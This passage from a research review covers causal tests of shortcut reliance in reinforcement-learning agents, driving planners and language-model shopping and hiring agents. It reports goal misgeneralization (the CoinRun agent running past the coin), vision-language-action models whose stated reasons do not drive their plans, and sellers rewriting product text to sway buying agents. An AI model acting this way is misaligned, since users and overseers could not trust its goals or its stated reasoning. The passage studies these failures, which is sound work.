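The agent that saw the objects without the background lost only one point to the lazy opponent, so what an agent learns in the original game can be enough to play the changed one. The agent that received a list of properties lost every point. It had no image that could look odd, and a stationary paddle still has an ordinary position, so only the combination of paddle and ball positions was new. That combination might have caused the losses for some other reason, but removing the opponent's position repaired the readable agent, so reliance on the opponent is the better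 explanation.

The table also suggests that a cleaner description of the scene does not prevent shortcuts. The list made the opponent's position very easy to use, and the agent seems to have used it. The results for the three kinds of boxes are less certain because the interval for the plain white boxes runs from −2 to 20.

Another control is to make a second change that is about as noticeable but should not matter. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this control in Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball against bricks. The researchers recoloured the bricks and, for comparison, the score display and the wall above the bricks, so that both changes affected a similar number of pixels. If an agent does worse only when the bricks change, general sensitivity to new colours is unlikely to be the cause. The match is only approximate,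 since changes of the same size may not be equally unfamiliar to a network.

Such controls are now easier to run because Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, rewrote more than 45 Atari games as editable code, so testers no longer have to search the console's memory. They trained PPO agents on 15 games and again found lower scores on most modified versions, including simpler ones. They caution that some modifications change the objective, the difficulty or the best strategy "in ways that make comparisons ambiguous". Their Pong modifications include an opponent that moves randomly, which breaks the correlation without freezing the paddle, and a score fixed at zero, which could serve as a negative control.

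The most direct test would measure the agent's actions instead of its score. A tester could pause the game as the ball approaches, place the opponent's paddle at several heights, and record where the agent moves next. An agent that relies on the opponent should move up when the opponent's paddle is higher and down when it is lower. Confusion alone would not produce that consistent pattern. The Pong results above are all final scores, which show that the agent missed the ball but not where it moved instead.

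### Competence in pursuit of the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of what they call goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible.

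Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. In the test levels, the researchers put the coin in random reachable places. The agent generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

The agent avoided the obstacles and reached the end of the level, which is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a collapse would be. If the new levels had been too hard, or had looked too strange, it should have died or got stuck. Instead, most of what it had learned still worked. The destination also fits a shortcut, because an agent that has learned to move right should end up at the right-hand end, whereas a confused agent would have no particular destination. The agent without memory in the earlier maze experiment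 showed its shortcut in a similar way, by nearly always going to the wrong end. A score of −15 in Pong is less informative, because an agent could get it by following the opponent or by moving almost at random.

Langosco and colleagues turned this reasoning into a formal test. Let τ be the path the agent takes. They compare two probabilities:

- p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R), the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some goal R
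- p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d), its probability if the agent is following some arbitrary rule d that need not serve any goal

η is the probability given to each goal or rule in advance. Goal misgeneralization means that the reward is low but p_agt is higher than p_dev on average.

The team tried this in a small grid world where each possible goal is a square. They calculated the negative logarithm of the probability of an agent's path under each hypothesis, so a lower value means a more probable path. For an agent that walked to the goal's old location, the value was 14.1 under the goal hypothesis and 30 under the arbitrary-rule hypothesis, which strongly favoured a goal. For an agent that got stuck, the values were 72 and 69, which slightly favoured an arbitrary rule. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments and that sensible probabilities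 for the goals are hard to choose in advance.

An agent's competence doesn't show which wrong goal it is pursuing. The CoinRun agent might have been moving right, or it might have been heading for the end wall, beside the coin's usual position. To find out which, the team made the wall permeable. The agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, which supports the "move right" explanation.

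PPO also trains a second component, the critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest values when the agent was just in front of the wall, so the two components had learned different shortcuts. Adding or removing the coin did not clearly change the critic's estimates at any stage of the level. Even so, an importance map for the critic highlighted the coin and the end wall.

Moving a familiar object can itself make a task harder. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere". Even an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it, so they also calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible. The trained agent missed it somewhat less often than this, so the coin may have had a small influence on its route.

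A second experiment avoided the problem of position by placing the goal at random. The team trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in mazes, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which suggests that it relied more on colour than on shape. Whether that was a mistake depends on what the designer wanted, because the goal in training was always both yellow and a diagonal line.

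Changing the training largely solved the problem in CoinRun. When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent was much more likely to go for the coin in the test levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere at test. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to pursue the moved coin without receiving any reward information in the changed levels, although it continued training there. CoinRun therefore passes the check that Kangaroo and Donkey Kong failed, because agents can learn to recognise and reach a moved coin. The original agent's failure was not due to an impossible task.

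## What have causal tests found in driving systems?

Tests of driving systems can measure effects more finely than the final scores in Pong. A typical end-to-end planner is a neural network that takes in camera images and the car's current speed and outputs a trajectory, which is a list of positions for the car over the next few seconds. A tester can remove a pedestrian from the input and measure how many metres the trajectory moves and in which direction.

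### Why ordinary scores hide reliance

Researchers usually score planners in open-loop tests, which compare the planned trajectory with the one a human driver took but never carry out the plan. The usual measure is the L2 error, the average distance between the two trajectories. A common data set is nuScenes, which contains recorded drives from Boston and Singapore. In a closed-loop test, the plan moves the car and so changes what it meets next.

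*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports that planners can reach state-of-the-art results on this measure in nuScenes using only the car's own motion, with no information about the road. The data set makes this easy because 75% of its scenes are straight driving, as Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *CausalVAD*. They describe the car's past motion as a shortcut much like the brake light in de Haan and colleagues' example. Such a shortcut works well in recordings but can fail once the planner drives the car.

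### Deleting the road users that do not matter

Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) at Google and Waymo ran an early large test of reliance in *Causal Agents*. They tested motion forecasters, which predict where a vehicle will go, on the path of the recorded self-driving car. Five people watched each 20-second scene and marked every car, cyclist and pedestrian that influenced the self-driving car. A road user counted as relevant if any of the five marked it, and the team told them to include doubtful cases. Even so, only 13% of road users counted as relevant, and just one person had marked 24% of those. The team then deleted every road user that no one had marked, which should not have changed the forecast.

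Each model outputs several candidate trajectories, of which the team used the best six. The model's error is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest candidate. The deletions changed this error by an average of 0.07 to 0.23 metres per scene, or 25% to 38% of the original error, depending on the model. Comparing average errors would have missed most of this change. For one model, MultiPath++, the average error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, because improvements in 43% of scenes offset much of the increase in others. The average absolute change was 0.141 metres. Even the absolute change can understate how far a forecast moved, since a trajectory can switch from one side of the true path to the other and keep the same error.

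Some of this change probably came from how empty the scenes had become, rather than from shortcuts. Deleting all the irrelevant road users changed the error by an average of 0.131 metres across models, but deleting only as many as there were relevant ones changed it by 0.051 metres. Deleting the relevant ones changed it by 0.145 metres, so the models were much more sensitive to relevant road users.

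Roelofs and colleagues also suggest this explanation, along with two that do involve shortcuts. A model may have overfitted to details such as the number of cars in a distant car park, or it may use other vehicles to infer where the road is. Some forecasts did ignore the map once those vehicles were removed. When one model was trained with stationary road users deleted at random, its average change fell from 0.226 to 0.183 metres and its ordinary forecasts became more accurate. This result fits all three explanations, because such training both makes empty scenes familiar and weakens the correlations behind the shortcuts.

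### Comparing influence with physics

Human labels are expensive, and deleting many road users at once doesn't show which of them moved the forecast. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), at the carmaker Geely, address both problems in *CADET*. Their tool audits a finished planner without retraining it, whereas CausalVAD tries to prevent shortcuts during training. It needs a planner that keeps an internal list of the objects it has detected. For each object, CADET does the following:

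1. It removes the object from the list, runs the planning stage again and measures how far the trajectory moves. Dividing this by the largest movement in the scene gives the object's influence I, between 0 and 1.
2. It calculates a physical score ρ for whether the object could affect the car: ρ = c · max(π, τ) · ω. Here c is the detector's confidence, π is the overlap between the object's expected path and the car's, τ is higher the sooner a collision would occur, and ω is a weight for the type of object.
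3. It combines the two as I · (1 − ρ) · (1 + λσ). The term σ measures how much the object's influence varies between conditions such as sun and rain, and λ sets the weight of that term.
4. It flags the object if the result is above 0.5, but never if ρ is 0.6 or more.

A flagged object is one that moves the plan a lot although, by the physical score, it should not matter.

To test the tool, Guo and colleagues wrote SpurGen, an artificial world of 400 scenes with a simple hand-written planner. The planner brakes for vehicles and pedestrians in its way, but it also has two planted shortcuts, braking for mailboxes in all weather and for billboards only in sunny weather. The table compares CADET with three simpler rules. Precision is the share of flagged objects that were planted shortcuts, recall is the share of planted shortcuts that the rule flagged, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

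| Rule for flagging an object | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High influence | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Low physical score | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Influence that varies with conditions | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| CADET | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Influence alone cannot distinguish the mailboxes from the car ahead, because the planner brakes for both. The physical score alone flags every roadside tree, even those that don't affect the planner's output. The third rule misses the mailboxes because the planner brakes for them in all conditions. It also wrongly flags pedestrians, because the planner drives more cautiously around them at night.

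SpurGen suits CADET well because both planted shortcuts involve stationary objects, usually beside the road, that have physical scores near zero. CADET would miss the shortcut in a planner that braked for the car ahead only when that car was red, because the car has a high physical score and CADET never flags such objects. The F1 of 0.92 therefore measures how well CADET detects reliance on the wrong object, but not how well it detects reliance on an irrelevant feature of an object that does matter.

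### A stability test that cannot fail

CADET can also mask the flagged objects and plan again. Guo and colleagues show that a planner repaired this way can pass a stability test by construction. The test deletes irrelevant objects and checks whether the plan stays the same. If the repair masks every object with a physical score below 0.2 and the test deletes those same objects, the planner no longer receives them, so deleting them cannot change its plan. The stability score was exactly 1.00 on all four artificial planners, however strongly each had relied on shortcuts.

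The team replaced this test with two that don't use the physical score to choose objects. One deletes stationary objects that SpurGen's generator had placed well clear of the car's lane. The other inserts a new irrelevant object and compares the plans with and without it. On the second test, stability was 0.822 without repair, 0.969 with CADET's repair and 0.993 when the repair masked everything with a low physical score. The circular test had therefore exaggerated the benefit only slightly in this case. The largest exaggeration for CADET was 0.064, on the planner with the strongest shortcuts.

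The cruder repair masked 67% of all objects, compared with 13% for CADET, and the planner still responded to real hazards about as well as before. It worked at least as well as CADET as a repair in this artificial world, but it cannot show which objects the planner had been relying on.

### The audit of a real planner

Guo and colleagues then audited SparseDrive, a public planner, on 81 frames from nuScenes with 4,016 detected objects. Removing an object with a high physical score changed the plan by 0.046 on average, measured relative to the original plan, compared with 0.005 for an object with a low score. The ratio of about 9.5 suggests that SparseDrive relies mostly on objects that could matter.

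The most influential low-scoring object in each frame, however, changed the plan by 0.048 on average, about as much as a typical high-scoring object. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that SparseDrive occasionally relies heavily on irrelevant objects. Selection may explain part of this result. The average frame has about 50 objects, most of them low-scoring, and the largest of dozens of values will be well above their average even if the differences are only noise. A fairer comparison would have been with the most influential high-scoring object in each frame.

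Masking the flagged objects raised the L2 error from 0.89 to 0.96 metres. The team argues that L2 error hardly reflects changes in reliance. But their own stability score also barely changed, from 0.887 to 0.896, so reliance may not have changed much.

### Erasing pedestrians from real images

CADET edits the planner's list of objects, so it doesn't test the detector that produces the list. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests the whole system by editing the camera image instead. It covers six released systems, of which three are conventional planners (LTF, DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2) and three are vision-language-action models (SimLingo, AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5), which combine a language model with a planner.

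Each system planned from the original frame, from a copy with a pedestrian erased, and from a copy darkened and tinted to resemble night. To erase a pedestrian, software cut out the figure and filled the gap with plausible background. The team then calculated two average distances over the first 2.5 seconds of the plan:

- F, between the original plan and the plan without the pedestrian
- I, between the original plan and the plan from the darkened image

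The darkened copy is a negative control, so I estimates how much the plan moves for reasons unrelated to the pedestrian.

The team checked the edits with a separate detector, which found the pedestrian in 100% of the original images, 8.5% of the erased ones and 89.9% of the darkened ones. They also pasted filled patches onto empty road to see whether the filling itself affected the plans. It had 5% to 17% of the effect of erasing a pedestrian.

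The team counted a response as genuine avoidance if the pedestrian's presence moved the plan by at least 0.5 metres and increased the average clearance by at least 0.5 metres. If there was a plan from the darkened image, F also had to exceed I.

The main experiment used 246 scenes from Singapore with a pedestrian near the car's path. The recorded car was standing still in most of them, so a plan to stay still is usually correct. The team therefore reran every scene with the speed input set to 4 and then 8 metres per second. The six systems and three speeds gave 4,428 cases. In 787 of them, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of the pedestrian's recorded path, so the pedestrian's presence should have changed the plan. Only 15 of these responses (1.9%) were genuine avoidance. The comparison with the darkened image cannot explain this low figure, because the team had no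 darkened-image plans at the two added speeds and so did not apply that condition there.

A second set of frames, from nuScenes, provides a profile of each system. The score for the benefit of seeing the pedestrian combines four measures of safety on a scale from −1 to 1.

| System | Planned distance, relative to the human driver's | Benefit of seeing the pedestrian | F divided by I | Collisions at 8 m/s, pedestrian visible → erased | L2 error in metres, visible → erased |
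|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 7.6% → 9.2% | 0.98 → 0.99 |
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 9.9% → 10.7% | 0.88 → 0.91 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 3.1% → 6.1% | 1.35 → 1.31 |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 40.5% → 36.6% | 3.28 → 3.35 |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 32.1% → 29.8% | 0.68 → 0.66 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 11.2% → 11.2% | 0.77 → 0.72 |

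Erasing the pedestrian changed the L2 error by at most 0.07 metres, which is much stronger evidence than the SparseDrive result that L2 error is insensitive to whether a planner sees the pedestrian. AutoVLA had the lowest L2 error, but at 8 metres per second its plans hit the pedestrian in almost a third of cases. DiffusionDrive rarely hit anyone, mainly because it planned to travel only half as far as the human driver. If new training lengthened its plans, collisions could become more common. The recorded human trajectories scored 0.57 for the benefit of seeing the pedestrian, but this is only a rough reference because human drivers also differ from these planners in other ways.

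In every system, darkening the image changed the plan more than erasing the pedestrian did. The comparison is uneven, because darkening changes every pixel while erasing changes only a small patch. Milder darkening would have given a higher ratio of the erasing effect to the darkening effect. Some change in the plan is reasonable, since a careful driver might slow down at night, but speeding up is hard to defend. In the dark, DiffusionDrive planned to go 37% faster, SimLingo 16% and LTF 12%.

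The open-loop design limits what can be concluded from the 1.9%. A car on the road keeps replanning, so a system that ignores the pedestrian in one plan may still brake in a later one. The added speeds also create contradictory inputs, because the images often come from a stationary car while the speed input is 8 metres per second. This could particularly confuse models that receive several successive frames. The recorded pedestrians cannot react to the car, and some may have crossed only because it had stopped. SimLingo was also at a disadvantage because it was trained in a simulator but had to drive from real images. The result does show that the systems' individual plans hardly respond to a pedestrian in the way, which is worrying for systems that are supposed to plan around people. It cannot be used to estimate how often they would hit someone. A closed-loop version would require software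 that redraws the camera images as the car moves, such as a learned world model.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a diagnosis carries over to another city. They wrote down seven predictions based on the Boston frames before computing any results for Singapore, and four held. The ranking of the systems by planned distance stayed nearly the same, but only 60% of the individual values fell within their Boston intervals. The number of frames needed depends on the question. Fourteen were enough to show that lighting moved the plans more than the pedestrian did, but determining whether a system responds to hazards at all could take from 57 to over 1,300.

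### Do the stated reasons move the plan?

Many vision-language-action models write a reason before they output a trajectory, for example that they will slow down because a pedestrian is entering the road. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, reports that some systems produce the text and the trajectory from the same visual features, and that the trajectory does not explicitly depend on the text. In those systems, the written reason may not tell a tester what the plan relied on.

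Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models can identify what matters in a scene. Their benchmark, *CausalDriveBench*, labels the visible objects in nuScenes scenes as active, dormant or distractors. A green light at a junction is active because the car proceeds in response to it. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb is dormant but would matter if they stepped out. A car parked out of the way is a distractor. The benchmark has 7,285 questions about these scenes. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing, and four models did worse than guessing.

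The models' accuracy on the questions was almost unrelated to the error of their planned trajectories (a correlation of −0.1). But with only 13 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship is still possible. Prompts that described a changed scene, such as a light that had turned red, gave clearer evidence. ORION's plan stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of these cases, and RecogDrive's in 89.0%.

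A direct way to test whether a model's stated reason affects its driving is to replace the reason and leave the images unchanged. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber, 2026) reports such a test of ORION in the CARLA simulator. ORION's text matched its actions well. At low speeds, they agreed in 96.5% of cases where the text called for acceleration and in 85.7% where it called for slowing down. Replacing the text showed that it affects ORION's plan, but not through its meaning. The researchers took a text that ORION had written before braking and inserted it at every step of another drive, which shortened the planned distance by an average of 0.437 metres. Inserting the same words shuffled into nonsense shortened it by 0.429 metres, and inserting text that only repeated the word "depicts" shortened it by 0.846 metres.

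In Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, the text matched the actions less well, but the plan responded to what the text meant. On an empty road, inserting a reason about a car ahead shortened the planned distance by 0.391 metres, while an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.083 metres. In a closed-loop run, the text about a car ahead reduced the distance travelled by 20.1 metres over 5.9 seconds. As a check on the method, the team reinserted each model's own text, and the plans did not change. CARLA's images are unlike the real images Alpamayo was trained on, and Nguyen and colleagues expect the text to have less influence when the model can interpret the images better.

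Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on recorded drives in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. Any new wording can move a plan a little, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. The table shows how far the plan moved on average, in metres, and includes the effect of blanking the cameras for scale. The last column shows how often a model that announced a move to the left or right ended up on that side.

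| Model | Text deleted | Decision in the text rewritten | Cameras blanked | Announced side reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.450 | 0.196 | 2.37 | 187 of 202 |
| ORION | 0.178 | −0.018 | 2.41 | too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.219 | 0.483 | 3.24 | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.005 | 0.639 | 3.28 | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA usually goes where its text indicates, but deleting the text changes its plan more than rewriting the decision does. Rewriting the decision does affect Alpamayo 1.5's plan, yet when its own text says left or right, the trajectory matches no more often than chance. This mismatch may be partly due to the measure, which records the side on which the trajectory ends. Alpamayo's text often describes a small nudge around an obstacle, and a car that nudges right on a road that bends left can still end up on the left.

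Manalu and colleagues call the link between reasons and actions weak, because rewriting the decision moved Alpamayo 1.5's plan only 19.46% as far as blanking the cameras did. Nguyen and colleagues call it strong in the same model. Their measurements are compatible, since both teams found that the meaning of the text affects Alpamayo 1.5's plan and has little or no effect on ORION's. They disagree mostly about what to compare the effect with, and the effect of blanking the cameras is a very demanding standard. Chembu and colleagues, by contrast, reported that contradictory reasons left Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory unchanged, but they tested only one scene.

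Alpamayo 1.5 responds more consistently to its text than the earlier Alpamayo-R1, but the reason is less clear. Nguyen and colleagues credit reinforcement learning that rewarded agreement between text and action. They also note that the newer model has a stronger language model and more training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes to check whether text and trajectory agree while the car is driving. Such a monitor could catch some of Alpamayo's contradictions, but ORION would usually pass even though the meaning of its text doesn't determine its plan.

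Having a model write an explanation can also change its decisions without making them depend more on the cause of danger. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) trained vision-language models on accident videos to choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping speed. Some models first had to write what would have happened without the cause of the accident. The researchers then masked either the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object or a piece of background. People changed their decisions mostly when the cause was masked. Without the written step, Qwen2.5-VL-3B changed its decision in 45.7% of cases when the cause was masked, 45.7% when an irrelevant object was masked and 45.8% when background was masked. With the written step, the rates were 52.4%, 54.6% and 51.9%, so the model still did not single out the cause. The written step mainly made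 it more cautious. On videos without accidents, it chose to stop or slow down 69% of the time, up from 25%.

### What each test treats as true

The driving tests use different standards for what should move a plan, and each can label a sensible response as a mistake.

| Standard | What the tester knows | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| A world written by its author, such as SpurGen | Which objects matter and which shortcuts exist | Real planners may have shortcuts the author did not think of |
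| Human labels, as in Roelofs and colleagues | Which road users people consider relevant | People disagree and overlook indirect causes |
| Physical rules, as in Guo and colleagues | Whether an object is likely to cross the car's path soon | An object can matter without being on a collision course |
| Edited real frames, as in Yang and colleagues | What the edit removed | Traces of the edit, and recorded people who cannot react |

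Roelofs and colleagues did not require their labellers to mark indirect causes. In a queue of five cars, the labeller had to mark only the one directly ahead. If the car at the front of the queue brakes, a good forecaster should take that into account, but the test may delete that car as irrelevant and count the resulting change in the forecast as an error.

Physical rules can also miss objects that matter. A van parked outside the lane gets a score near zero, although a careful driver slows down because a child could be behind it. The physical score also includes the detector's confidence. If the detector is unsure about a pedestrian in the road, the score falls, and a planner that brakes anyway can look as if it relied on something irrelevant. In CausalDriveBench, a language model drafted each causal graph, and human reviewers had to correct 46% of them, mostly because the model had misjudged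 whether an object mattered.

Deleting one object at a time can also miss a real cause. Roelofs and colleagues give the example of two pedestrians who both block the road. Removing either one leaves the correct plan unchanged, so CADET would measure no influence for either, even if the planner responded perfectly to both. Yang and colleagues largely avoid this problem in their count of 787 cases, because they include a case only if the plan without the pedestrian would have come within a metre of that person. If a second pedestrian would have stopped the car anyway, the case would not have qualified.

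Roelofs and colleagues released their labels and suggested using them to test automatic measures of relevance. Testing CADET's physical score against these labels would show how often it rates a road user as irrelevant when all five labellers had marked that road user.

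## What have causal tests found in language models that make decisions?

Language models also make decisions, for example by choosing products for a shopper or scoring job applicants. Their input is mostly text, which a tester can edit more easily than a camera image. Researchers have used two main designs to test these decisions. In one, they build each option from separate attributes, such as a product's price and rating, and vary every attribute independently. In the other, they generate whole texts from a structural causal model (SCM), so that changing one concept also changes whatever it affects.

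The first design measures an attribute's direct effect on the decision, and the second measures its total effect. If an applicant's race affects their education in the SCM, for example, only the second design lets the education change along with the race.

### A mock shop with shuffled products

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, 2025) introduced ACES, a mock online shop that shows an agent eight products and lets it buy one. The researchers created 500 random scenarios in each of eight product categories. They shuffled the products' positions, varied their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and added tags such as "sponsored" or "overall pick" at random. Real shops often put popular products near the top of the page, so their sales records confound position with quality, a problem that shuffling removes.

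The team analysed the agents' choices with a conditional logit model, which gives each product j a utility:

U_j = β_pos · position_j + β_tag · tags_j + β_price · ln(price_j) + β_rev · ln(reviews_j) + β_rat · rating_j + θ_j + ε_j

Each β is the weight of an attribute, θ_j stands for everything fixed about the product, such as its brand, and ε_j is random noise. The model treats the agent as buying the product with the highest utility. The noise has the same distribution as in Oberst and Sontag's Gumbel-max model, which makes the probability of buying product j

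P(j) = exp(V_j) / Σ_k exp(V_k)

where V is the utility without the noise. The ratio of two products' probabilities is therefore exp(V_j − V_k), which depends only on the difference between them. For Claude Sonnet 4, the coefficient for the top row was 1.224. If two products differ only in that one is in the top row and the other in the bottom row, the odds are exp(1.224), or about 3.4 to 1, in favour of the one in the top row. A product that the agent bought 10% of the time in the bottom row would sell about 27% of the time in the top row.

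The same coefficients show how much a position is worth in money. Claude Sonnet 4's price coefficient was −1.623, so a product could move to the top row, cost exp(1.224/1.623) = 2.1 times as much, and sell as often as before. With GPT-4.1, the price could also have roughly doubled, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash it could have risen by only about 17%.

The table shows how other changes would affect a product that the agent buys 10% of the time. The price and review rows follow from the published coefficients.

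| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price 10% higher | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

All three models preferred cheaper, better-rated products with more reviews, as a sensible shopper would. Their reliance on position is harder to judge. Real shops often list relevant products first, so position can indicate relevance, but few shoppers would want an agent to pay twice as much for a product because of where it was listed.

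No single position was best for every model. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one product 4.5% of the time when it appeared in the bottom right corner. Moving the product to the middle of the top row would increase its sales about fivefold, but moving it to the top left corner would increase them only half as much. When the team replaced the web page with a plain text list, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first position and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third, so the effect of position doesn't depend on images or page layout.

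Telling the models to ignore position did not remove the effect. In the text list, Gemini 2.5 Flash's coefficient for the third position, compared with the last, fell only from 0.677 to 0.514, which is within the margin of error. The same instruction reduced its coefficient for the "overall pick" tag from 3.175 to 1.773, so an instruction about one factor can change how much a model relies on another. When the prompt also told the model to prioritise price, the price coefficient tripled and none of its position effects was clearly different from zero.

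The team also tested whether sellers could exploit these agents. A second model rewrote one product's description, and the agents shopped 200 times before the change and 200 times after it, with the same shuffles. The product's market share rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the buying agent. Three quarters of the rewrites made no clear difference, while the most successful one added 23.6 points. The test shows that wording affects the choice, but it doesn't show which words matter, because each rewrite changed many at once.

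These three models date from 2025. Besbes and colleagues later tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. Price, ratings, reviews, sponsored tags and platform endorsements had effects in the same directions as before, and the effect of position still differed between models.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) describes ABxLab, a tool that varies prices, ratings and psychological nudges in a realistic web shop. In over 80,000 experiments with 17 models, these changes shifted the models' choices substantially and predictably. The researchers point out that agents make biased choices even though they don't have the cognitive limits that shape human biases.

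### Position effects in 2026

Newer studies report position effects of different sizes, partly because they tested different models and tasks. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), a panel of models chose from lists of five hotels. Moving a hotel from first place to fifth lowered its chance of being recommended by only 3.7 percentage points on average. Most models hardly responded to position, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the first hotel by about 26 points. The study could not separate a preference for the first position from a preference for the letter that labelled the option.

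*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found a smaller but persistent preference for the first option, which the agent chose in 56.3% of 14,976 trials and in about 65% when little else distinguished the products. The study measured how much extra an agent would pay for a product with a persuasive cue. For GPT-4o choosing headphones, a cue of authority was worth 19.8% of the price. Such figures are meaningful only if the cue appears equally often in each position. With images, position determined the choice almost completely, so the team could not measure the cue's value.

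People can be more sensitive to an option's position than language models are. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found that when options were in random order, most models had a low position bias and people had a higher one. In another condition, the most popular options came first, so the effects of popularity and position couldn't be separated. The researchers acknowledge that this could have made people seem more responsive to popularity, relative to the models, than they were.

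*Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared data on human shoppers with 7,000 sessions by five language models. The models searched more widely than people. Like people, they were less likely to inspect products further down the list, but the effect was smaller. Position affected their final choice mainly when they were set to reason less, so a test result at one reasoning setting may be wrong for the same model at another.

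In a task with several steps, a product's position can affect both whether an agent inspects it and whether the agent buys it after inspecting it. *CAVEAT* (2026) describes an experiment with 60 shopping sessions per condition. When an inferior product was in its normal place, agents visited it in 45 sessions but never bought it. After the researchers moved it to a sponsored slot near the top, agents visited it in all 60 and bought it in 48. If the slot had only attracted more visits, purchases should have stayed close to zero, since no earlier visit had led to a purchase. The move probably also added a sponsored tag. In ACES, which varied position and the tag independently, the tag reduced sales, so position is the more likely cause of the increase.

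### Shortcuts stored in memory

Many agents now keep a memory of past tasks, and this memory can contain misleading correlations. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) gives the example of an agent doing household chores. The type of chore, such as heating food, determines both the right action and which memories the agent retrieves. The agent can then learn to go to the microwave whenever a memory mentions one, even if the chore doesn't require it.

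The study added four memory systems to three language models and tested them on tasks that included online shopping. Without memory, Qwen3.6-27B scored 29.7% on the shopping tasks and followed this kind of confounded cue in 14.3% of cases. With AriGraph, a memory system that links related entries, it scored 83.5% but followed such cues in 63.8% of cases. Some increase in cue-following is expected, because an agent without memory has no stored cues to follow. The researchers identified misleading cues from statistical associations and an assumed causal graph rather than by changing one memory at a time, so this is weaker evidence of reliance than the shopping experiments. It still raises the possibility that an agent could pass a test with an empty memory and later learn shortcuts from its own experience.

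### A full factorial test of hiring

In a full factorial design, a tester uses every combination of attributes instead of drawing them at random. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) used this design at Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers, in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*. They built 10,800 profiles of software developers and 16 project descriptions, and asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate the probability of hiring the developer in each of the 172,800 pairs on a 10-point scale. They gave the model no instructions about fairness, to observe its default behaviour.

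Every attribute varied independently of the others, so a simple linear regression could estimate the average effect of each. The table compares profiles to a reference candidate, a man with a European name who matches the project in every respect.

| Difference from the reference candidate | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Less experience than required | −2.25 |
| No completed projects on the platform | −1.2 |
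| Very different technical skills | −0.7 |
| Wants remote work, but the project is on site | −0.5 |
| Daily rate above or below the client's offer | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| Female European name | +0.002 (not significant) |
| Male Arabic name | +0.001 (not significant) |

Adding up these effects explained 90% of the variation in the scores. Most of the weights seem reasonable, but the penalty for asking for too little money is questionable. One of the model's explanations was that a low rate "may indicate limited experience", but the profile already stated the applicant's experience, and the design held it fixed. The model was apparently using the rate as a sign of quality even though it had better information.

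Names had almost no effect on average, but they had small effects in opposite directions for different candidates. An Arabic name lowered the score of an otherwise perfect candidate by 0.026 points. It also made the penalty for having no completed projects 0.068 points larger and the penalty for too little experience 0.071 points smaller. A man with an Arabic name therefore scored about 0.09 points less than an equivalent man with a European name if both had no completed projects, but about 0.05 points more if both had too little experience.

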